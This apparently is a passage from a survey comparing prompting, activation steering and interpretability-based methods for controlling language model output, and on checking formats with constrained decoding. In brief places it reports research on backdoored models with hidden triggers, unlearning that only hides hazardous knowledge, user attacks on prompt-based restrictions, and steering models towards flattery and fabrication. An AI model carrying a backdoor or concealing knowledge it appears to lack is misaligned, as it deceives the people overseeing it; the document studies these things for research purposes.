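Wu and colleagues compared prompting with several kinds of training. LoRA trains small matrices that it adds to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations in several layers. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains a single vector per concept. Difference-in-means is the averaging method from the previous section. A linear probe is a simple classifier of activations whose weights can also serve as a steering vector.

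They also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. This table averages steering scores over the two layers used in each model, and detection scores over all four tasks.

| Method | Steering, 2B (0–2) | Steering, 9B (0–2) | Detection |
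|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting and LoReFT tied on the smaller model. On the larger one, prompting's score rose by half, while the scores of most other methods barely changed. Prompting was still far from reliable on the larger model. Its average score was 1.07 and the maximum per reply is 2, so up to 46% of replies could have scored zero.

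Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, which puts fine-tuning in second place. But LoReFT edits the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged, so it could equally be called activation steering. The methods at the top of the table were trained directly to produce the wanted text, unlike those at the bottom. The exception is a vector that scored only 0.03, which Wu and colleagues trained this way but without ReFT-r1's extra detection objective.

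Difference-in-means detected concepts as well as any other method, but the task was easy for any method with labelled examples, and even a classifier that only counted words reached 0.91. Detection performance was a poor guide to steering performance, since the linear probe recognised concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for getting the model to produce them.

A lack of tuning can't explain the weak results for activation steering. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, kept the strength that the judge scored highest, and tested it on five other instructions. For prompting, they used one prompt per concept and did no tuning. Anyone copying the steering procedure would have to generate and judge 70 replies for each attribute before using its vector.

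The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a more serious worry because it also wrote the training examples. In a small check in AxBench, five people rated 30 replies each, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57). That is only moderate agreement, but only a bias specific to one method would change the ranking.

### A defence of sparse autoencoders

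Wu and colleagues conceded that bad labels partly explained the autoencoders' poor results. Language models had written the labels, and many described particular words instead of broader ideas. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually responds to scores of any kind, boosting it won't make the model write about baseball.

Jørgensen and Hansen based their reply on this weakness. Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, tag their own posts by topic. Jørgensen and Hansen ran posts from eleven forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in the rest. They ignored tags with too few posts, dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several forums, but still scored below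 prompting.

They don't dispute AxBench's low scores, and they got roughly the same ones when they steered with 100 random features under the published labels. They say AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so strength is unlikely to account for the difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once to get this improvement, and some of their checks help to separate the effects. The selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their published labels, so part of the gain came from discarding features that steer badly. The new labels also helped. With them, the gap between feature steering and prompting nearly closed on the concept rating alone, whereas it stayed wide with the published labels. But prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on AxBench's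 concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier targets. The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain LoRA on the tags. If LoRA had gained as much as prompting did, the autoencoders would not have caught up with it.

This shows that some autoencoder features can steer, but it may not help a user who needs a particular concept. AxBench tested that situation by starting from a list of concepts and looking for a way to produce each one. A company that wants formal letters is in the same position, because it can't switch to another concept that has a better feature. When AxBench used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score stayed at 0.16.

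Supervised labelling also removes much of the practical appeal of autoencoders, which is that they need no labelled examples of the attribute. Anyone who has such examples can instead use them to compute a difference-in-means vector or train a LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, see its value mainly in research, and report that they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

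### Broad requests and exact ones

SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, sorts its 72 concepts for personality, sentiment and language features into three levels of detail, whereas AxBench's concepts are not ordered by difficulty. For example, a model might have to express autonomy at the coarsest level, do so by presenting decisions as its own at the middle level, and include the word "self-authored" at the finest level. GPT-4.1-mini rates each reply from 0 to 4 on concept, instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, as before.

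The tested methods include RePS, which Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. It trains a steering vector on pairs of answers with and without the concept, so that the steered model prefers the answer with it. These are the scores on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three domains:

| Method | Coarse | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
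| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |

In the paper's text, the score for difference-in-means falls from 2.76 to 0.07, but the paper's detailed results average to the figures above, which also match its reported overall score of 1.98. By either set of figures, difference-in-means did no better at the finest level than no steering. Increasing the steering strength damaged the replies without producing the required word.

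At the coarse level, both kinds of vector matched prompting or slightly beat it. This result depends on how good the prompt is. Adding three worked examples to the prompt hardly helped on Gemma, but on Llama 3.1 8B it raised prompting's coarse-level score from 2.85 to 3.33, well above the 2.87 for RePS.

A uniform shift suits general enthusiasm better than it suits a word like "hooray", which has to appear in one place. The same was true of rhyme in Subbiah and colleagues' tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because RePS also adds one fixed vector and still reached 1.92. An average of activations may contain too little information about a single rare word, and training on the output can recover that information.

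A prompt avoids this difficulty because the instruction can name the word. This may also help explain prompting's lead on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow. In the clerk's case, formality resembles the coarse requests, for which a vector is a reasonable choice, while a fixed number of sentences is closer to the fine ones.

### Copying what a prompt does to the activations

A prompt also works by changing activations, so researchers can measure its effect and try to reproduce it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took replies that a model had written under a prompt and ran them through the model with and without that prompt. The difference in activations is the prompt's effect on each token. When the prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B for flattery, the effect was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others, whereas ordinary activation steering applies the same strength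 to every token.

Their replacement computes a separate strength for each token from that token's own activation:

a′ = a + α × max(0, w · a + b) × z

Here z is the steering vector, α is an overall strength, and w and b determine how much steering each token gets. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, an activation of (3, 1) gets a strength of 1, and an activation of (1, 2) gets none. Training adjusts w, b and z until the activations without the prompt resemble those with it. The strongest version does this at every layer.

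On AxBench's layer 20 tasks, it scored 0.871 on the 2B model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. The gains came from expressing the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

Varying the strength by token explains only some of this. With the same training at every layer but equal strength on all tokens, the scores were 0.783 and 1.053. When Heyman and Vandeputte changed only one layer of the 9B model, token-specific strengths made almost no difference (0.900 with them and 0.903 without), but both scores were far above the 0.322 for difference-in-means at that layer. On that model, learning from the prompt's activations mattered much more than copying how the prompt's effect varies from token to token.

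Token-specific steering strengths mattered more for personality traits. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, flattering users and making things up, and compared how strongly the models showed these traits at a fixed level of coherence. When they steered at one layer, token-specific strengths raised trait scores by 10 to 12 points out of 100. Token-specific steering at all layers also beat prompting, by about a point on two Llama models and by 12 points on Qwen2.5 7B.

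Prompting still did better than activation steering on exact format instructions for Gemma 2 9B, which followed 85.7% of them when prompted and 71.9% under the best activation method. On three smaller or older models, the results were close or favoured steering. Five of the twelve instruction types include a detail such as the number of sections, and a vector trained for "several sections" cannot specify how many. When those five types were excluded, the all-layer method beat prompting on three of the four models.

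Combining prompting and steering worked better than using either alone. Adding single-layer, token-specific steering to the prompt raised Gemma 2 9B from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. Mistral 7B rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. A company that already has a decent prompt may gain more by adding steering than by replacing the prompt. It would need a working prompt either way, because the steering method learns from replies in which prompting succeeded.

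Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, copied a different property of prompts, their position before the reply. They steered only the last token of the prompt, or a few tokens starting there, and then let the model write without further steering. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of continuous steering and did less harm to general abilities. It was competitive with prompting, and better in some settings. It even affected the format of a final answer given after a stretch of reasoning.

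They also proved that, under certain conditions, shifting one existing token's activation changes an attention head's output exactly as adding a prompt token would. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. The proof covers a single layer and holds the surrounding activations fixed, so it makes the behavioural results less surprising but doesn't explain them.

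### Counting the side effects

AxBench's score covers fluency and relevance but no other side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, using eleven measures of harm, including effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. They ran each adjustable method at a range of strengths and tracked how the harm changed as the concept appeared more strongly in the output.

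They confirmed that Heyman and Vandeputte's method beats prompting on the AxBench score. But on either model, any activation method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more harm on average across the eleven measures. The table shows this trade-off in part of their results for the 2B model, for which they fixed one steering strength per method. Both changes are on the 0–2 rating scale, and the last column shows how much of the improvement in overall score remained when users wrote in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

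| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Effect kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Prompting, fixed wording | 0.77 | 0.30 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | 1.31 | 0.48 | 92% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 46% |

The average over eleven measures depends on how they are weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both concept and harm. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the figure was still about 90%. A user who needs the concept in nearly every reply, and can tolerate some irrelevance, might still prefer the stronger method.

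The table also shows that "prompting" covers methods of different quality. In the first row, a language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept, while the second row used one fixed sentence with the concept filled in. The fixed sentence produced less of the concept and reduced relevance nearly three times as much. In this study, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the prompts and training examples, and GPT-4o-mini only judged the replies. Prompting still did well, so a judge's bias toward its own writing probably doesn't explain the earlier results.

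However, all the AxBench-style tests reward a model for bringing up something the user didn't ask about, which instruction-trained models have learned to avoid. A formal tone doesn't conflict with a request for an apology, so the clerk might see a smaller loss of relevance.

### Larger models and users who resist

Wu and colleagues tested RePS with 100 concepts on Gemma 3 12B and 27B, the largest models in these comparisons. Across four Gemma models from 2B to 27B, RePS substantially narrowed the gap with prompting.

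Extending the ranking to the much stronger models of late 2026 is risky. Prompting should benefit from better instruction following, such as GPT-5.5 showed in the LIFT test, but trained vectors can also benefit from model size. In the scores that Heyman and Vandeputte collected, a single RePS vector rose from 0.606 on Gemma 2 2B to 0.892 on the 9B model, and prompting improved by the same 47%. Difference-in-means started much lower and improved in one layer but not in the other, so different activation steering methods may scale differently.

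A user who resists the company's control could change the ranking of these methods more than size does. In nearly all of these tests, the user's message is neutral about the attribute. Yang and colleagues included attempts to obtain harmful answers, but they measured whether steering weakens a model's refusals, not whether a user can undo the steering. Prompts are vulnerable to such resistance, and the models in Geng and colleagues' study often failed to give the system prompt priority.

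Wu and colleagues tested this by using RePS to suppress a concept while the user's message was written to bring it back. Such attacks often defeated a prompt that told the model to avoid the concept, but models steered with RePS resisted them. The company's program adds the vector whatever the customer types, so no message can turn it off. A trained vector may therefore be the better choice for a chatbot that must stay off a topic against its users' wishes, even though a prompt gives better results with users who cooperate.

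## Does explaining a model help to control it?

The methods that steered best in the comparisons above required little insight into the model, since prompting needs only words and training a RePS vector needs only examples of the wanted text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, have hoped to control models more directly by understanding them. They reason that someone who knows how a model comes to write casual letters should also know what to change to make the letters formal.

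### Three positions

Optimists hold that understanding a model's internals yields control over it, because a researcher who finds the parts that compute a behaviour has also found the parts to change. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that such understanding is possible, since a network's own neurons are legible building blocks and people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Understanding has also led to control in some cases. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

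Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, use control to test explanations. If a feature encodes references to Paris, turning it up should make the model mention Paris more often. If it doesn't, the feature's label may be plausible but wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similarly practical approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific problems.

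A third view is that explaining a model and controlling it are separate abilities. An explanation often identifies something that accompanies a behaviour, but control requires something that causes it. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this view in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, arguing that detecting a situation and acting on it are separate computations inside a language model.

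### Finding a fact and editing it

Many researchers have checked their claims about where a model stores something by editing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence of storage is stronger, that the edit had to be made there, or that no other place would have been better.

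They compared the two directly, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact in the model, they used causal tracing. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" 90% of the time. A program adds noise to the words "Eiffel Tower", which lowers that figure to 10%. It then restores the original activations at one layer and measures how far the figure recovers. If restoring layer 6 raises it to 60%, layer 6 seems to carry the fact.

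Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of different layers to make the model give a new answer. The tracing results were almost no use for predicting which layer was best to edit. The choice of layer alone predicted an edit's success far better.

This result is possible because tracing shows where information passes through the model, and an edit elsewhere can still override that information. The result therefore leaves open whether tracing is right about where facts are stored, but it does rule out using the trace to guide editing, at least for these methods.

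### Intervention as a test of explanations

Bhalla and colleagues put four interpretability methods into a common form so that they could compare them. Each method translates an activation a into a list z of features that people can read. A researcher changes one feature and translates the list back. In simplified form,

z = a · D

a′ = z′ · D⁻¹

where D is the method's dictionary, z′ is the changed list and D⁻¹ reverses the translation, approximately if no exact inverse exists. For most of the methods, the program set the chosen feature to a multiple of the largest value in the list. If the largest value was 5 and the multiple was 1.2, the feature for "yoga" went to 6, whatever it had been before.

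The four methods are the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and linear probes. The logit lens, the simplest, uses the model's own output weights as the dictionary, so each feature stands for one token in the vocabulary. The tuned lens adds a learned correction. For the probes, the program added the probe's weights to the activation, as with a steering vector.

The test covered ten topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in a 30-token continuation. The models were GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A language model rated coherence, and the correlation between its ratings and people's ranged from 0.71 to 0.94.

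The two lenses did best of the four methods. When they kept the text within one point of its normal coherence, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. In every model that could follow a prompt, which GPT-2 small could not, asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the four methods. Turning up an autoencoder feature for yoga led Gemma to write "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree". The probes steered poorly, much like those in AxBench, even though each had classified its topic with 100% accuracy on training and test sentences.

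The lenses' lead is weaker evidence of good explanations than it seems, because the test counted whether the word "yoga" appeared, and a logit-lens feature for "yoga" is by definition a measure of how strongly the activation favours that token. The lens had no feature for writing in French, one of three harder attributes that Bhalla and colleagues tried. They consider lenses useful for explanation but unlikely to steer effectively in real applications.

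Successful steering is also weak evidence for any particular explanation. The autoencoder features pushed activations in directions nearly at right angles to those of the lenses, even for topics where both succeeded. If two such different changes both make the model write about yoga, that result can't show that either one is how the model normally represents yoga. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, looked for the matching autoencoder features inside steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. They were among a vector's 20 strongest features at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. The vectors may work in some other way, or the feature labels may be wrong, as in the dispute over AxBench.

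A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because the label may be wrong or the change may have pushed the activations so far outside their usual range that later layers couldn't process them. Bhalla and colleagues' test is therefore most useful for identifying labels that appear useful for control but aren't.

### Detecting invented names without being able to act on it

Galeone and colleagues measured the gap between detection and control for two behaviours, mostly in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. One was formatting. When asked for JSON, a format for structured data, the model always wrapped it in the backticks that mark a code block. The choice depends on the first token, which is either an opening brace or three backticks.

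A language model scores each token by multiplying the final activation, number by number, with that token's output weights and adding up the results. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the weights for the backticks from those for the brace and scaled the difference to length 1:

d = (w_brace − w_backticks) / ‖w_brace − w_backticks‖

An activation's position along d showed whether the model was about to wrap its output. Adding d in layers 20 to 25 at a strength of 3.5 stopped the wrapping in every test query, and the answers remained correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect. The same direction both detected and controlled the behaviour, partly because d is defined to raise the brace's score relative to that of the backticks.

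The other behaviour was making up answers about things that don't exist. The model usually answered questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" with an invented city. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated questions about invented names from questions about real ones, with an AUC (the measure AxBench uses for its detection score) of 1.000.

Galeone and colleagues found that two signals that distinguished invented names from real ones were of little use for control. The first, the average difference between activations for invented and real names, separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and invent more. The second was an autoencoder feature that was active for 88% of invented names and no real ones. Boosting it had no effect, even at 50 times its normal strength. A third signal, a direction built from the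 output weights of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", worked better, reducing made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%.

They then built a refusal direction from the output weights of openings such as "No" and "cannot", minus those of openings such as "The" and "Yes". The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "Unfortunately" direction, so adding 1 unit of that direction moves the activation only 0.12 units towards refusal. Its cosine with the average-difference direction was −0.06.

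The value of 0.12 recurred in a narrow range, from 0.12 to 0.20, in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and it was the same in Gemma 2 2B before instruction tuning. Galeone and colleagues regard it as a stable signature of the gap. Their word lists suggest a duller explanation. Each direction is an average over one list minus an average over another, and the lists overlap: "I" counts towards both directions, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts towards one and against the other. If the output weights of different words were otherwise unrelated and equally long, the overlap alone would give

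cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The stable value may thus mostly reflect the choice of words. If so, the two directions have even less real alignment, and the link between detection and control is weaker still.

### Whether the angle predicts steerability

Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine of such an angle can predict if a behaviour can be steered, and concluded that it can't. When they built the JSON detector from average activations instead of output weights, its cosine with the controlling direction was also close to chance, although JSON formatting is easy to steer. Their two detectors of invented names both worked almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there isn't a single detecting direction from which to measure the angle.

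Other models' behaviour also varied without a matching change in the angle between their detecting and refusing directions. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented name, although its two directions were almost as far apart as Gemma's. Something these directions don't capture must connect detection with refusal in that model.

The two behaviours did differ in whether the controlling direction also worked as a detector. The brace direction had an AUC close to 1, while the refusal direction had an AUC of only about 0.7 for separating invented from real names. With only two behaviours, a link between detection and steerability is still a hypothesis.

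*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a predictor that correlated well with steering effects. It measures whether a concept shows up when the activations are read through the model's own output weights, not the angle between two separately built directions, so its success need not contradict this negative result. For five families of factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B, a nonlinear classifier could find the concept at layer 15, but the predictor was zero and steering had no effect. Steering began to work only in late layers, where the predictor rose above zero. Both papers fit the idea that a readable concept is steerable when it lines up with what the model is about to write.

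Galeone and colleagues also tried to close the gap by turning the detecting direction 15 degrees towards refusal, which raised its component along the refusal direction from 0.12 to 0.37. On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. The experiment doesn't show that the rotation caused the increase, because it didn't compare the rotated and unrotated directions on these questions. In a preliminary test with 20 invented names, all angles from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates of 80–90%.

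A test on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, found a similar gap. Earlier work at Anthropic had shown that simple probes on the activations of a model with a known backdoor can predict when it is about to misbehave. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) built a direction from the same six questions as those probes and tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. This direction worked no better than random ones. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

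### One direction with four effects

Hopes of using explanations to control models rest largely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activations. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) makes this idea more precise with two claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first is that a model combines concepts by adding their vectors, and the second is that a longer vector means a more intense concept or more confidence that it is present. If both held, doubling a formality vector would make a letter more formal, and adding a brevity vector would make it short as well.

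Hewitt constructed a counterexample to each claim. Gradient descent produced a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, one of them negative sentiment, depending only on the strength:

v × α₁ → task 1, v × α₂ → task 2, v × α₃ → task 3, v × α₄ → task 4

At each strength, the vector steered towards that task alone. In the other experiment, two vectors each steered well towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

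Ordinary neurons can produce this kind of effect. Suppose one neuron in a later layer outputs max(0, s − 1), where s is the steering strength, and another outputs max(0, s − 3). The first neuron promotes a gloomy tone. The second promotes French and suppresses the gloomy tone by twice its output. At s = 3, the push towards gloom is 2 and the push towards French is 0. At s = 5, the push towards gloom is 4 − 2 × 2 = 0 and the push towards French is 2.

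One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. They were optimized by gradient descent to have a bizarre property, so they may reveal nothing about the directions a model uses for its own concepts. Averages of real activations, or autoencoder features, might behave better.

Hewitt sees no reason to call averages of activations more natural than vectors from gradient descent, but grants some merit to one argument that they are. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and vectors from gradient descent generally steer better while preserving text quality. Anyone who relies on the distinction should define naturalness exactly and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt grants that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may truly be linear.

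The reply shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't settle how often ordinary vectors behave like this. Two constructed cases prove that the hypothesis can fail in common language models, but not that a formality vector computed from 300 pairs of letters will turn into something else at twice the strength. The problems found with ordinary vectors are milder. Some traits peak and then fade as strength rises, and some side effects differ in sign between one direction and the other. A company can guard against all these problems by testing the exact vector, strength and combination it plans to use, as Hewitt recommends.

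Someone who tried Hewitt's vector at only one strength would label it a negative-sentiment vector. That label could pass Bhalla and colleagues' test, even though it would be wrong at the other three strengths.

### Neurons that people chose by reading them

The strongest recent evidence that explaining a model helps to control it comes from individual neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the fact that each neuron in certain parts of a language model computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activations. Each of these neurons is thus a built-in steering vector that is active in particular contexts.

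Shone and Dunlap steered models without training a vector on labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using descriptions of them, the passages that activated them most strongly, and readings of what they add to the output. In open-weight models, steering with these neurons' vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons were also better than keyword and similarity search at detecting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better still.

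This reverses the pattern in AxBench, where linear probes detected concepts almost perfectly but steered badly. How Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons probably matters here. A probe learns whatever distinguishes one group of inputs from another, while they also considered what each neuron writes. The companion piece, *Part 1*, gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates did not mention John, so it left out the most useful fact for steering.

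Bhalla and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the lenses' success: lenses are designed to reveal the next token, whereas probes and autoencoders may tend to capture information about earlier text. On this view, explaining what a component contributes to the output helps with control more than explaining what activates it. Several of these experiments are consistent with this idea, but none tested it separately.

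Even output-based labels can be too coarse to show which feature to use for steering. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes ten groups of three to five autoencoder features with similar labels. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all looked as if they could be about blue before closer examination.

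It is also unclear how far the neuron results extend. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable, which would make this kind of selection easier. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) praises that work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to models with secret architectures. Matching trained steering methods is also easier than matching a good prompt.

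### Can control replace explanation?

If explaining a model is an unreliable way to control it, a company may be able to do without explanation, and for the clerk's apology it mostly can. A clerk who can reliably get two formal sentences doesn't need to know why the first draft was casual, which layer handles formality, or which websites the model learned "regret" from. Control and a quick check replace explanation here because the clerk reads every letter before sending it, can judge whether it is good enough, and loses only a few seconds if it isn't.

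The conditions don't hold when the output has already had consequences, when nobody can inspect every output, or when the output doesn't reveal the problem. Testingthewaters recalls that a founding paper of mechanistic interpretability was written in 2021 with such cases in mind, in the hope of explaining harmful behaviour and perhaps anticipating it in models not yet built.

Suppose the company also lets the model decide small compensation claims, and it refuses one. The company could steer the model towards approving the same claim, but that wouldn't explain the refusal. Changing the input explains a little more. A clerk could run the claim 100 times with the customer's postcode and 100 times without it. If the model refused 30 times with the postcode and 10 times without it, the postcode evidently affects its decisions. But the comparison can't show whether this customer would have been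 refused without the postcode. CTRL's ranking of control codes had a related limit, since it showed which sources a text resembled, not which ones had influenced it.

A model's description of itself is not a reliable guide to how it will behave. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering vectors to four open models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. The directions that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their behaviour. A model steered until it describes itself as cautious could therefore still act recklessly.

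Being able to control a model also doesn't mean being able to predict its behavior. Steering experiments show what happens on the inputs tested, and many steering vectors weaken or fail when the prompt or task changes. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internals can help predict its behavior on untested inputs. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: a string passes if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, or it passes if the parentheses are properly nested. Only new strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers of each but isn't properly nested, could show which rule a network had learned.

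All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. Some had attention heads that tracked where nesting went wrong, and these networks usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Li and colleagues could therefore predict a network's behaviour on unseen inputs by looking inside it as it processed familiar ones.

They then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which erased the pattern. In networks with the most common kind of nesting head, this strengthened the nesting rule, so the heads were a sign of the rule even though they weakened it. The explanation predicts correctly but fails a test of control, which is a problem for anyone who accepts only explanations that pass such a test. Tests on familiar strings would also have been misleading, because the change lowered accuracy there by only 0.6% on average.

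These networks are tiny, and the researchers could compare hundreds of them on a task whose possible rules they already knew. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a commercial chatbot that learned different rules. The experiment shows that it is possible to predict a model's behavior without being able to control it, but not that anyone can yet make such predictions for a large model.

Control can hide knowledge that an explanation of the model would reveal. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored worse on questions about the subject, which made them look controlled, but evidence from their neurons suggested that most of the unlearning methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A company that tested only the models' answers would not know that somebody might recover the knowledge.

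A customer who wants to contest the refused claim needs to know specifically why the model refused it. If it refused because a photograph was missing, the customer can send one. If it relied on the wrong delivery date, the customer can correct it, and if it relied on the postcode, the customer can object that the postcode is irrelevant. The company's ability to produce an approval gives the customer none of these grounds. It shows only that the company could have decided otherwise, and only the company can use it.

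Mechanistic explanations don't automatically fill that gap. A list of the 100 neurons that contributed most to the refusal would be no easier to dispute than the refusal itself. The company could instead write down its rules for compensation, have a clerk or an ordinary program apply them, and use the model only to word the letter. The customer could then challenge the rule or the facts without needing an explanation of the model.

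## Checking that control worked

A company that uses a model only to word its letters still has to know whether the letters came out as requested. The most secure check is a program that makes a wrong output impossible, but this works only for the output's form. For everything else, the company has to test a sample of outputs, and the reliability of the result depends on the quality of the sample and the scorer.

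### Guaranteeing a format

Suppose the parcel company also wants a record of each complaint in JSON, with the parcel number, the length of the delay in days and its cause. A JSON schema is a machine-readable description of the fields such a record must contain and the kind of value each can hold.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual method. A parser, which is a program that tracks where an unfinished text stands in a grammar, returns the tokens that can come next. The sampling program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

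q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / Z if the parser allows xᵢ, and 0 if it doesn't

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. For example, the parser might allow digits but not the word "three" after the field name "days_late".

In 2023, users of commercial models couldn't do the masking themselves, because services such as OpenAI's did not show probabilities for the whole vocabulary. By early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered a structured mode in which the provider does the masking, according to *ExtractBench* (2026).

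Anthropic's *structured outputs* documentation promises valid JSON with every required field and the right types, with two exceptions. A safety refusal takes priority over the schema, and a reply that reaches its token limit can break off mid-record. *ExtractBench* adds that each provider's structured mode accepts only part of the JSON Schema language. In its test on company filings with a 369-field schema, no output was valid, with or without the structured mode. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 real schemas and found that the schemas still posed a significant challenge.

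Where constrained decoding's guarantee holds, it covers only the form of the output. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of them produced valid output on only 11 or 13 tasks, but with constraints all five did so on all 14. Some of the content improved too. Two models had written a receipt's prices as text, and forcing them to write numbers gave the correct prices.

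Another task required a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B output only the search call, with or without constraints, and the schema allowed this because it required only one action. Llama 3.2 1B output both calls under one of the constraint systems and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A stricter schema could have forced Qwen to include an email but couldn't have supplied its content.

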